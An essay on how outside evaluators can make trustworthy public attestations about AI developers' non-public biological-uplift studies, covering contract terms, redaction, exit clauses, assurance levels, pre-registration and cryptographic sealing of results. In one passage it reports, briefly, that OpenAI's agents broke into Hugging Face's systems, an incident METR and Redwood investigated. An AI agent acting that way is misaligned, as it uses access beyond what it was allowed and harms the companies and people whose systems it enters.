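A developer's verdict on its own model is a self-assessment, however carefully worded. An attestation is a signed public statement by an outside party that has seen non-public evidence. It could give a resolver an answer from someone with less at stake than the developer. The public would learn the outsider's conclusion, but the tasks and transcripts would stay private.

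Readers can't repeat an outside evaluator's work, so they have to judge the evaluator's statement by how it came to be made, which depends largely on the evaluator's contract with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes these contracts as individually negotiated and strictly confidential, and notes that sometimes even the evaluator's name stays secret. OpenAI has published some of its confidentiality and publication terms, and two organisations that tested its models in 2026 have described theirs.

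### From contract to publication

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, has published the principles it follows in every assessment. It asks the developer for a version of the model as close as possible to the one going on sale, and for another without safety filters or training, because an attacker might get past those safeguards. It chooses its own methods, and if it thinks its access was too limited to judge some risk, it says so in its public report.

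SecureBio keeps some of its test tasks entirely to itself. When it runs private tests for a developer, it reports only overall scores and withholds the solutions so that the developer can't tune a model to particular tasks.

The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to redact, but it has no authority to remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio also redacts hazardous material on its own initiative, after checking it against its list of requests that models should refuse or consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. When it redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

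Finally, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, but only "where public disclosure is appropriate", so that nobody takes its findings out of context. A forecaster therefore can't count on a report after every assessment, although under these principles SecureBio, not the developer, decides whether to publish.

METR had weaker terms when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of June 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text, with an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions or tone because of the review (METR, 2026). But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

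METR's terms varied a good deal within the year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes two other METR projects. In one, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the other, METR reported on risks at four developers.

| METR's work in 2026 | Developers' power over the text | What readers could learn about changes |
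|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | OpenAI had to approve it and could block some conclusions | METR changed no conclusions |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms | How significant the redactions were |
| Frontier Risk Report | None of the four developers had to approve it | Some supporting context is missing, with no mark at each gap |

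It is mildly encouraging that OpenAI did not block METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had little reason to block it, because METR had concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Outsiders cannot know whether the informal understanding would have held if METR had concluded the opposite.

### SecureBio's reports on two models

According to its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. Because of their training, the models still refused some requests, and in one set of protein-design tasks they refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. Three of its scientists also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the models.

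The report gives scores for each test and describes the tests in general terms. Where it quotes a refusal, bracketed labels such as "[dual-use objective]" replace the aim of the task and the correct answers. Readers can follow what happened and see where details have been removed without learning what the task was.

SecureBio had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get past the safeguards. In its overall conclusion, it called the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "a critical biosecurity consideration", but it did not say whether the models actually give such help, so the conclusion could not settle a question about whether GPT-5.5 had crossed a threshold.

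For the next model, SecureBio also tested a "railfree" version, which had no filters and had not learned to refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* summarises the results and refers readers to a longer technical report for the methods and all the scores. It concludes more firmly that the model "provided meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", though people still had to make up for the model's limited judgement.

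A question about whether an outside evaluator would report meaningful uplift could resolve as YES on that sentence, but the running question could not, because it is about novices and the sentence is about experts. SecureBio's staff also reached their conclusion by working with the model themselves, without a comparison group that had only the internet.

In its system card for the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI treats all three models as High in biology and chemistry, the same wording it used for ChatGPT agent. The public therefore has a precautionary label from the developer and an outsider's favourable judgement of the model's usefulness, but no ratio from either.

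### Benchmark scores in place of people

Most of the numbers in SecureBio's reports come from benchmarks. On its 322-question test of practical virology, the later GPT-5.5 version scored 52%, higher than any of the human experts who took it. This compares a model working alone with an expert working alone, so it doesn't measure uplift. A model can answer more questions correctly than an expert without being able to help a beginner complete a laboratory procedure.

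SecureBio has a practical reason to rely on benchmarks. It had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week, whereas the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial worked for eight weeks. Outsiders who get only a short period of access just before release can't run their own laboratory trial, but they could check the data from one that the developer had already finished, which takes much less time.

Even a plain benchmark score needs careful labelling. The later GPT-5.5 version scored 53.2% on World Class Bio, a test of very rare specialist knowledge. In its summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio reports that the new model scored 68% on the same test, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for the older model. The two figures for GPT-5.5 probably refer to different versions or settings. A question asking whether GPT-5.5 would score above 55% would have resolved differently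 depending on which figure the resolver used.

### Four levels of disclosure

*Embedded Assessments* sets out four levels of public disclosure, which suit any outside review.

| Level | What the public gets | What a resolver can settle |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing | Nothing, not even whether a review took place |
| A statement that a review occurred | The developer, the purpose and the dates | Whether a review took place |
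| A summary report | Scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | The running question, if the findings address the factor of two |
| A detailed report | The above, with methods, evidence and open questions | Also questions that turn on how the study was done |

The second level is easy to overrate. *Embedded Assessments* warns of a false sense of security if people take a developer's participation as evidence that its practices are adequate. The second level is still useful to forecasters because it confirms that a study or review exists.

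A summary is enough for most questions, provided that the evaluator answers in the question's terms. A resolver can't determine from the phrase "substantial uplift" whether the success rate with AI was more than twice the rate without it. A detailed report might let the resolver calculate the ratio from the number of people who succeeded in each group, but it also takes longer to clear for release and contains more that an attacker might use. An evaluator who knows the question's wording beforehand can state in one sentence whether the ratio was above two.

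*Embedded Assessments* recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. It mainly covers how developers monitor and control the AI agents they use internally, where readers need the evidence to judge the proposed repairs. For a weapons-relevant trial, detail is more dangerous and a resolver needs less of it, so a precise summary seems better.

### Editorial control and redaction

An evaluator with editorial control decides what its report concludes and how to phrase it. The developer may correct errors of fact and ask for redactions, ideally within a fixed time so that it can't delay the report past a deadline. An evaluator without editorial control may have to publish, under its own name, a conclusion that is a compromise with the developer.

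A broad enough right to redact can defeat editorial control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers should be able to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. That would let developers remove much less than OpenAI could remove from the Hugging Face investigation. But "commercially sensitive" could still be read to cover unfavourable findings, because a finding that a model helps people make weapons could badly hurt its developer's sales. Where the two conflict, the ban on removing unfavourable findings has to take priority.

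Readers also need to know whether the redacted passages affect the report's conclusions. Evaluators can tell them in a materiality statement, which reveals almost nothing hazardous because it is essentially a yes-or-no answer.

A redaction can be immaterial to one claim and decisive for another. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model gives "some uplift" and redacts the ratio. The evaluator could honestly say that the redaction does not affect this conclusion whether the ratio was 1.8 or 2.3, but the running question would resolve differently in each case. To be useful to a resolver, the materiality statement has to refer to the exact claim in the question.

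### What a blocked report gives away

An exit clause is a contract term that lets a developer block publication of an evaluator's findings. In the version that *Embedded Assessments* considers, the developer would still have to disclose the review's purpose and dates, so forecasters would know that a review took place even if its findings were withheld.

Evaluators also make mistakes, and a forecaster has to allow for them. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model really gives uplift of the size in question. An evaluator reports uplift for 90% of the models that give it and, mistakenly, for 5% of those that don't. These figures are invented. Two hundred reviews would on average divide like this:

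| | Evaluator reports uplift | Evaluator reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives uplift | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Model does not | 6 | 114 | 120 |
| Total | 78 | 122 | 200 |

The probability of uplift is 72/78, or 0.92, after an adverse report and 8/122, or about 0.07, after a reassuring one. If evaluators published every report, 39% of the questions would resolve as YES, close to the true 40%, but 14 of the 200 resolutions would be wrong.

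Suppose developers now block half of the adverse reports and none of the reassuring ones. Of the 39 blocked reports, 36 concern models that do give uplift. If a forecaster knows that a review took place and that the time for publication has passed without a report, she should put the probability of uplift at 36/39, which is again 0.92. She learns as much about whether the model gives uplift as she would from reading the adverse report. This is because developers in this example block adverse reports without regard to whether they are correct, so the blocked ones contain the same share of mistakes as the published ones. The figure would be the same if developers blocked a tenth of adverse reports, or all of them.

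The resolver loses a great deal of information to the exit clause because he may rely only on published findings. The forecaster loses little, since he can reason about the clause. Under a default-NO rule, only the 39 published adverse reports count, so the share of questions that resolve YES falls to 19.5%. If the resolver instead annuls the questions with blocked reports, the share is 24%.

The figure of 0.92 also assumes that only adverse reports go missing. If a tenth of the reassuring reports also fail to appear, perhaps because the staff were busy, the figure falls to 0.72. If instead developers can tell which adverse reports are mistaken, and block all six of those along with half of the correct ones, it falls to 0.86.

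As with unannounced studies, silence is much weaker evidence of uplift when outsiders can't distinguish a blocked report from no review. If we add 200 similar models that nobody reviewed, 80 of which give uplift, outsiders see no report for 239 models, 116 of which give uplift. Silence then raises the probability of uplift only from 0.40 to 0.49. A developer that wants to conceal a result would therefore gain far more from hiding the review than from blocking the report.

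### Whether exit clauses are worth having

The argument for an exit clause is that developers may not agree to a review without one. *Embedded Assessments* accepts that such a clause could make them more willing, but calls for guarantees that developers can't block findings.

With the clause, all 200 developers take part and the public sees 39 adverse reports. Suppose that without it half of them refuse, regardless of what they expect the evaluator to find. Then 100 reviews take place and the public again sees 39 adverse reports, but they are now a representative share of the total. In this case, dropping the clause greatly reduces the number of reassuring reports without reducing the number of adverse ones.

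If the developers that refuse are mainly those with something to hide, the adverse reports disappear anyway, and the clause with its compulsory notice would have been better. Such selective refusal seems quite likely, since a developer has usually run its own tests before inviting evaluators in. *Embedded Assessments* raises a similar worry that developers may commission discretionary reviews when they expect good news. The best solution is an advance commitment, with the terms agreed before the developer knows its results.

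### Payment, repeat business and choice

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without payment. It discloses in its public reports whether it was paid, and it never accepts funding that depends on the results. These rules follow AEF-1, a standard SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations.

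Brundage and colleagues agree that payment should not depend on the findings but don't think this is enough, because an evaluator may still believe that a favourable report will bring more work or better access. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. If every client paid the same, an evaluator would need at least ten clients to stay within the first limit and seven to stay within the second. There are barely that many frontier AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary.

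Other sources of funding would help evaluators. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, on the grounds that philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small. But a fund can't give evaluators access, and no developer has to invite an evaluator back. SecureBio ends its summary for GPT-5.6 Sol by thanking OpenAI for the opportunity and saying it looks forward to further engagement with developers, which is ordinary courtesy but also reflects this dependence.

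Dependence of this kind undermines reassuring reports much more than adverse ones. Suppose the evaluator in the 200-review example, hoping for more work, softens a third of its adverse reports into reassuring ones. The probability of uplift after one of the 52 remaining adverse reports is still 0.92. But there are now 148 reassuring reports, and 32 of them concern models that give uplift, so the probability of uplift after a reassuring report rises from 0.07 to 0.22. Readers therefore have little reason to discount an adverse report because the evaluator relies on the developer.

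The developer's freedom to choose its evaluator has a similar effect. If it could quietly hire five evaluators with the error rates above, and their mistakes were independent, a model that gives uplift would get at least one reassuring report 41% of the time. A reader who saw only that report should put the probability of uplift at 0.21 rather than 0.07. In practice, evaluators use similar tests and tend to make the same mistakes, so hiring several would help the developer less. For the same reason, agreement between two evaluators is weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

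Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent such shopping, public registers of conflicts of interest, and waiting periods for people who move between evaluators and developers. They acknowledge that there are few qualified experts and that strict rules could exclude many of them. An evaluator can at least disclose its other ties and say who selected it, which takes little effort and excludes no experts.

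### How deeply the evaluator looked

Even an honest, independent evaluator may have seen very little. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical length | Basis for the conclusion | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through an outside connection, with the company's statements largely taken on trust | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
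| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Mainly direct evidence, including repeats of some internal tests | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verification designed to catch active deception, down to the hardware | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

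Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are very rough. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 looks like AAL-1 at most. METR had much deeper access during a staff member's three weeks inside Anthropic in March and during six days at OpenAI in the summer, but both visits were far shorter than AAL-2 requires and covered narrow subjects.

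It is much easier to attest the outcome of one named trial than to attest that nobody has found uplift. To attest a YES, an evaluator needs to confirm only one study that found uplift. An AAL-2 audit could do this, because the auditor would work from the trial's own data and could catch a company that had picked out its most favourable results. Attesting a NO on a question about *any* controlled study would require knowing that no other study had found uplift, and even an AAL-3 auditor could confirm this for only one company.

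Developers sometimes refuse to show an evaluator what it asks for. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses without an adequate reason, as in other kinds of auditing, with a fair process for settling disputes. A resolver shouldn't treat that inference as a finding of uplift but does need to know about the refusal, because "no evidence of uplift" is a much weaker conclusion if the evaluator asked for the trial data and didn't get it.

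### The developers' view

The companies themselves propose a smaller role for outsiders. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but not replace it. Developers would bring in outsiders where appropriate and give them only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues also want access in proportion to the risk, but deep enough to convince outsiders who distrust the company, and they would let the auditor pursue concerns more freely as the level rises.

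OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise presents outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. On that view, an outside report is one input to the developer's decision. But the report may be the only source that someone resolving a forecasting question can use, so the resolver needs it to be complete on its own.

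The Forum distinguishes confirmation, in which an outsider checks the developer's own tests, from robustness testing, in which the outsider applies its own methods, as SecureBio does with its benchmarks. Outsiders can also supplement a developer's staff by designing tests for internal use, but this work need not lead to a public statement.

Confirmation is the most useful of these for the running question. An evaluator could recalculate the ratio from the individual results, check that the groups were comparable, and read the rubric that the public can't see. The Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Anthropic's ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 would have been an obvious candidate because it was close to the threshold of 2.8. An outside evaluator with the participants' scores could have explained what the ±13 percentage points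 meant without publishing any of the rubric.

The Forum also acknowledged in 2025 that such work had no set standards. AEF-1 has since supplied some, mainly on access, independence and disclosure. An evaluator can meet all of them and still publish a conclusion that doesn't resolve any forecasting question.

### The minimum contents of an attestation

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), separates what to publish from what to withhold in much the same way as the Frontier Model Forum's tiers. It also recommends that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and give a confidence interval with almost every result. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74% to 89%, so an evaluator could not be sure that the model's true accuracy was above 80%.

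An attestation that has to settle a question can omit much of what a full scientific report would include, but it needs some things that such a report might leave out:

- **The claim.** The evaluator repeats the question's wording and states whether the evidence meets each condition.
- **The evidence.** It identifies the study and its completion date, and says whether it examined individual results or only the developer's summary.
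- **The comparison.** It gives the model version, the safeguards in force, the participants' level of skill and what the other group could use.
- **The result.** It gives the ratio with its uncertainty, or at least says on which side of the question's threshold the ratio falls.
- **The limits.** It lists any access that the developer refused and says whether it looked for other studies.
- **The redactions.** It says who removed material, on what general ground, and whether any of it could change the answer to this claim.
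- **The terms.** It discloses who chose and paid the evaluator, any other ties, and whether the developer could edit or block the statement.
- **The signature.** A named person signs and dates it and says where corrections will appear.

For an invented trial, all of this fits in a paragraph:

> We examined each participant's results from one trial that the developer completed on 3 March 2027. In the trial, 34 of 80 novices who had the model with its safeguards switched off completed a weapons-relevant laboratory workflow, compared with 14 of 80 who had internet access only. The ratio is 2.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.2), which meets the condition "at least twice as often". The developer gave us all the data we requested. We did not look for other trials. We left out the protocol and the workflow's name because they are hazardous, and neither affects this answer. The developer chose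 us and paid our costs. We have no other ties to it, and it could not edit or block this statement. The lead evaluator signed this statement on 20 May 2027. We will post any corrections on our website.

This statement would resolve the running question as YES whether "find" requires only a ratio of two or also a statistically significant difference. An attacker would learn that a model helped novices with some workflow, but not which workflow or how.

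## Committing to disclose before the results are known

An outside evaluator can attest to a trial's result only if the developer shares the data, and a developer that has already seen an alarming ratio has good reason to withhold the data. A disclosure commitment avoids this problem because the developer publicly promises, before it knows the results, to publish a stated conclusion whatever it turns out to be. The promise is easier to make then because the developer can still hope for good news.

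### The parts of a commitment

The invented trial in the attestation above, with 80 novices in each group, could have had an entry like this in a public register before it began:

| Part | Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The study | One trial with 160 novices, a named model and a weapons-relevant laboratory workflow | Denying that the trial took place |
| Primary outcome | Share of each group that completes the whole workflow | Switching to a more convenient measure |
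| Threshold | A ratio of at least 2, whatever its confidence interval | Redefining uplift afterwards |
| Completion date | Last session by 5 March 2027 | Calling the trial "ongoing" for years |
| Verdict | One of three sentences, printed in full | Vague or softened wording |
| Deadline | 90 days after the last session | Publishing too late to matter |
| Exceptions | A named committee, which rules before the trial ends | Discovering a hazard only when the result is embarrassing |

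The first of the three sentences might read, "Novices with the model completed the workflow at least twice as often as novices with only internet access." The second would replace "at least" with "less than", and the third would report that the trial ended without a usable result.

Committing to the wording in advance also makes an extreme result safer to publish, because a developer would publish the same words for a very large ratio as for one just above 2.

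The entry also has to cover awkward cases. With a hard workflow, it could easily happen that nobody in either group finishes. There is then no ratio, but "at least twice" is technically satisfied because twice zero is zero, so the entry should specify beforehand that the second sentence applies. A developer that sees the trial going badly may also be tempted to stop early and use the third sentence. To prevent this, the entry could list the only acceptable reasons for using that sentence, such as too many participants dropping out, and leave the decision to stop early to someone who doesn't know which group is which.

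### What a kept promise leaves open

If the holders of all hundred studies in the earlier disclosure example made and kept this promise, the resolver would record 40 YES and 60 NO, which matches the truth. Anyone could also easily spot a broken promise, because a registered study would have passed its deadline without a verdict.

The promise doesn't cover unregistered studies. A developer could run a small private trial first and register a full one only if the private result was reassuring. The registered studies would then understate uplift, even though the developer had kept its promise. Ethics boards are in a good position to require registration because they review most trials with human participants before the trials begin. But they may never hear of an informal test on a company's own staff.

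Researchers can also change their main outcome after seeing the results. If a trial has five independent tasks and AI affects none of them, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A team that could choose its main outcome afterwards would therefore often have a significant difference to report, and a team that wanted a reassuring result could choose a task that showed none. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the ratio was 0.79 for the core sequence but 1.25 for cell culture alone.

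Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a registered design. Hong and colleagues registered theirs before participants began work, and later made two changes that affected the main result. They cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because the volumes of material they had supplied made the original target unrealistic. They also replaced their statistical test because it was unsuitable for so few successes. They made both changes before unblinding, when the analysts did not know which participants had used AI, and the paper reports both. A register could accept changes that are made before unblinding and reported, and reject any made afterwards.

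This trial also seems to have come closer to a disclosure commitment than any other published uplift study. It had a public registration, a fixed main outcome and a separate analysis plan. For the random assignment, the researchers registered in advance when they would take numbers from a public source of randomness, so nobody could try several assignments and keep a convenient one. But registration fixed only what they would measure. The advisory board, which included representatives of two of the trial's funders, had to authorise publication, and the paper describes no earlier promise to publish whatever the trial found.

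### How well clinical trials keep the promise

Medicine has tried this on a large scale. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of certain clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of collecting the last participant's data on the main outcome. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until a rule that took effect in 2017 settled the question. The rule also confirmed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day.

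DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry and identified every trial that was clearly due to report by 16 September 2019. They left out 666 trials whose sponsors had obtained an official delay, which is available for treatments not yet approved and in exceptional circumstances.

| Trials due to report | Number | Share |
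|---|---|---|
| Reported on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Reported late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not reported | 1,523 | 36.2% |
| Total | 4,209 | 100% |

The share of trials reported on time stopped rising in July 2018. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest share, at 31.4%. After adjustment for other differences, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. Sponsors with the most registered trials had almost twelve times the odds of those with the fewest. This is mildly encouraging for uplift studies by large AI developers, which can afford staff to track deadlines, but less encouraging for studies by small research groups and government agencies.

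DeVito and colleagues attribute the poor record partly to a lack of enforcement. They estimate that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by then, but they found no record of any. The agency told them it aimed for voluntary compliance.

The deadline still had some effect. Sponsors submitted results much more often as the due date approached, and the median delay was 424 days, only 59 over the limit. A rough comparison with Britain also suggests that a legal duty helps. According to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, about 90% of the universities' trials had no results in the American registry in October 2020, and the American law applied to only four of the trials that were due. Some universities may have published results elsewhere, so the true gap is probably smaller.

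*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that finished collecting their main data between 2014 and 2017. Researchers registered only 64% of them in advance. They published results in some form for 58% within two years and 81% within five. Many results that seem withheld are therefore just late, but a forecasting question with a one-year limit would still resolve without them.

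A promise that holders keep as often as American sponsors reported could help or do harm, depending on who breaks it. Suppose that 64 of every hundred holders publish their verdict whatever it is, and that the other 36 go back to disclosing half of the findings of uplift and 90% of the rest. A default-NO rule would then give about 33 YES resolutions, much closer to the true 40 than the 20 without any promise. But if all 36 broken promises concealed findings of uplift, only four YES resolutions would remain, which is far worse than the 20 without any promise.

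The audit can't show which case is closer to the truth for medicine, because it counted missing results without knowing what the trials had found. However, it could count them only because sponsors had registered the trials. In the bad case, forecasters would see 36 overdue studies and know that between 4 and 40 studies in total had found uplift. DeVito and colleagues also set up a public website that names each overdue trial and its sponsor. A similar list for uplift studies would be easy to maintain because there are so few.

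### When the clock starts

People who find security flaws in software also use fixed deadlines. They report a flaw privately to the program's maintainers and give them a limited time to fix it before publishing the details. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) promised to publish certain documents about each flaw Anthropic's model had found, no later than 135 days after reporting it.

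A fixed limit matters because repairs are slow. On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard of these reports showed 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers, who had, to the company's knowledge, fixed 629 of them (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the reports were very recent, but publishing only after a fix would have kept most of the details private indefinitely.

The dashboard also shows a weakness in counting the 135 days from the report to the maintainer rather than from the discovery. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, but people can check them only so fast, so for most of them the 135 days had not started. Checking candidates first is reasonable, since many may be false alarms. But if the deadline for disclosing an uplift result ran from the end of a review, a developer with an awkward result could leave it "under review" for as long as it wanted. An uplift register should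 instead count from the final measurement, as the American law on clinical trials does.

Unlike the software deadline, an uplift deadline shouldn't cover the technical details, because nobody can patch a dangerous laboratory method the way they can patch a program. The verdict can be published on a fixed date, but whether to publish the details has to depend on how hazardous they are.

### Deciding on exceptions

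Someone has to judge whether a claimed hazard is real. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes that, for safety research in general, a committee consider each request to restrict material. The committee includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company's own safety team may replace the outside expert where the knowledge is proprietary, but important safety claims still need a named external reviewer. Claims that justify releasing a model need a formal body with standing members and recorded minutes.

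The committee has to complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible the harm is and how large it would be.
3. Whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk.
4. Which level of disclosure applies: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders only, or delayed release.
5. A date or condition for reconsidering the restriction.

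A missing part is itself a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee then publishes a log entry with the level of disclosure, the categories of material withheld, a basic rationale, the date for reconsideration and its members' names. Anyone may challenge the restriction, its continuation past the review date, or the committee's independence. A challenge goes to a second committee, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision.

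This would be much better than a developer's unexplained claim of "public safety". The named members have reputations to lose, and forecasters can see from the log that a study exists. But the lead researcher, who may work for the developer, votes on the restriction, and up to half of the appeal committee can be people defending their own decision. The review date may fall after a forecasting question has closed.

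Navaie's log could also reveal the result. If committees restrict alarming findings more often than reassuring ones, a visible restriction is evidence of uplift, as is any withheld study known to exist. The committee could avoid this by ruling on all the verdict sentences together, before unblinding. If it thinks the alarming sentence is too dangerous to publish, it blocks the reassuring one too, so a restriction reveals nothing about the outcome. The developer then has a reason to argue for publication, because a restriction would also block any good news. The committee could still restrict details after seeing the data.

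Navaie describes the whole scheme as a proposal that has not been validated. He tested a related scoring guide on eight published papers, with a second person scoring three of them, but this did not test the committee procedure. He compares his approach to the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing methods private but publish trial protocols and safety data. The comparison is useful for separating evidence from dangerous detail, but it is less reassuring about compliance, because sponsors missed the legal deadline for 59% of the trials in the American audit.

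### Sealed records

A developer that can't publish a result yet can use a cryptographic hash to prove later that it didn't alter the result. The hash is a short fingerprint of a file, calculated with a standard public formula. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash.

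Sealing a report takes five steps:

1. The developer finishes the report, including the verdict sentence.
2. It generates a long random string, r, and joins it to the report, m.
3. It calculates the hash, c = H(r ‖ m), where H is the formula and ‖ means "joined to".
4. It publishes c in the register and keeps r and m private.
5. Later it gives r and m to the resolver, who repeats the calculation and checks that he gets c.

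The random string r prevents guessing. Suppose the report follows a standard form and outsiders can predict everything in it except the number of successes among the 80 people in each group. Then there are only 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible reports. Without r, anyone with a laptop could quickly hash them all and see which one matched the published hash. If r is 256 random bits, each report has about 10⁷⁷ possible strings, far too many to try.

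If the hashes match, the resolver knows that the developer had this exact report when c appeared in the register, but not that the report is true. Carlini and colleagues, who published hashes of their unreleased documents, point out that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents and that the files could be empty. A developer could invent its data, commit to the report and disclose it on schedule, and still pass every check.

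The hash doesn't prove that the developer has revealed every result either. A developer could hash one report that finds uplift and another that doesn't, then reveal whichever suited it. The register can prevent this by allowing only one hash for each registered study and never deleting an entry. Anthropic's dashboard includes a ledger of 7,349 hashes that partly works this way, because withdrawn entries stay listed with their hashes and dates. However, the ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared there. For a forecasting question with a strict deadline, someone other than the developer should record the date.

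A developer could also seal a report and never open it. If it opened only its reassuring reports, it would recreate the original bias, and if it lost r, it could not prove what it had sealed. The commitment therefore needs an opening date, and an outside evaluator should hold a copy of both r and m from the start. To check for invented data, the register could choose some studies by lottery for independent verification, which is another of Navaie's ideas. If it checked one study in five and always detected a fabrication, a developer that fabricated three would have about a 49% chance of being caught, since 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

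The developer can seal the parts of a report separately, each with its own random string. It could open the verdict to the public and the participants' results to an evaluator, while keeping the laboratory protocol sealed. If it also sealed the protocol at registration, before the trial begins, an evaluator could later confirm that the developer had tested the workflow it originally chose, even though the public entry would describe it only as "a weapons-relevant laboratory workflow".

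### Tests in secure hardware

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not how the numbers in it were produced. For automated tests, special processors can help show how. They run a program in a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor hashes the program and signs the hash and the output with a key built into the chip.

An evaluator could load its private questions and grading program into such a machine, and the developer could load its model. Neither would see what the other had loaded. The signed output would show that this grading program, applied to a model with this hash, produced this score. If the developer published the hash of the model it later released, outsiders with the released files could check that it was the model tested. For a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, they would need similar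 proof from those servers.

The signature doesn't show that the questions are good or that a high score means uplift. Its reliability also depends on the chip's security, and researchers have broken several designs of this kind. Most importantly, the running question is about people in a laboratory. A protected program could calculate the ratio from the participants' results without revealing them, but it couldn't verify that 34 people had completed the workflow and that nobody had entered a false number.

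## Forecasting inside classified systems

Attestations, disclosure commitments and sealed records all give a public resolver part of a hidden result. A government can instead keep the result classified and ask cleared forecasters, meaning people it has authorised to see classified information, to make the predictions. If the resolver is also cleared, a question can name the exact laboratory workflow and the resolver can read the study. American intelligence agencies ran a forecasting platform on a classified network for about ten years.

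### The Intelligence Community Prediction Market

In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at $0.60, the traders together put the chance of the event at about 60%. In 2003, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned a market on events in the Middle East. The market closed a day after its public unveiling because of an outcry about "betting on death", according to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions*.

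The Director of National Intelligence's office for analytic standards tried again in 2010, together with IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence services. Their Intelligence Community Prediction Market ran on a classified network that only US government intelligence analysts could use. Participants traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) gives an estimate of 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, though only several hundred took part regularly.

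Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, describe how they turned statements from intelligence reports into market questions. In their invented example, a report warns that one group might confront a rival militia, which could lead to widespread fighting. The matching question is whether the two will have a lethal confrontation, defined as at least 100 deaths within a week with at least ten on each side, before 1 January 2014. The organisation that wrote the report reviewed the wording of each question, and its reviewers did not trade on the market.

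Administrators resolved questions using reports from BBC News, Reuters or The Economist, or at least two independent reports or "products" (the agencies' usual term for written analyses). They could also use other sources, provided these did not contradict the news or multiple classified products. If the answer was still unclear, they could consult outside experts or void the question. These rules allowed classified evidence, but Stastny and Lehner do not report how many questions needed it.

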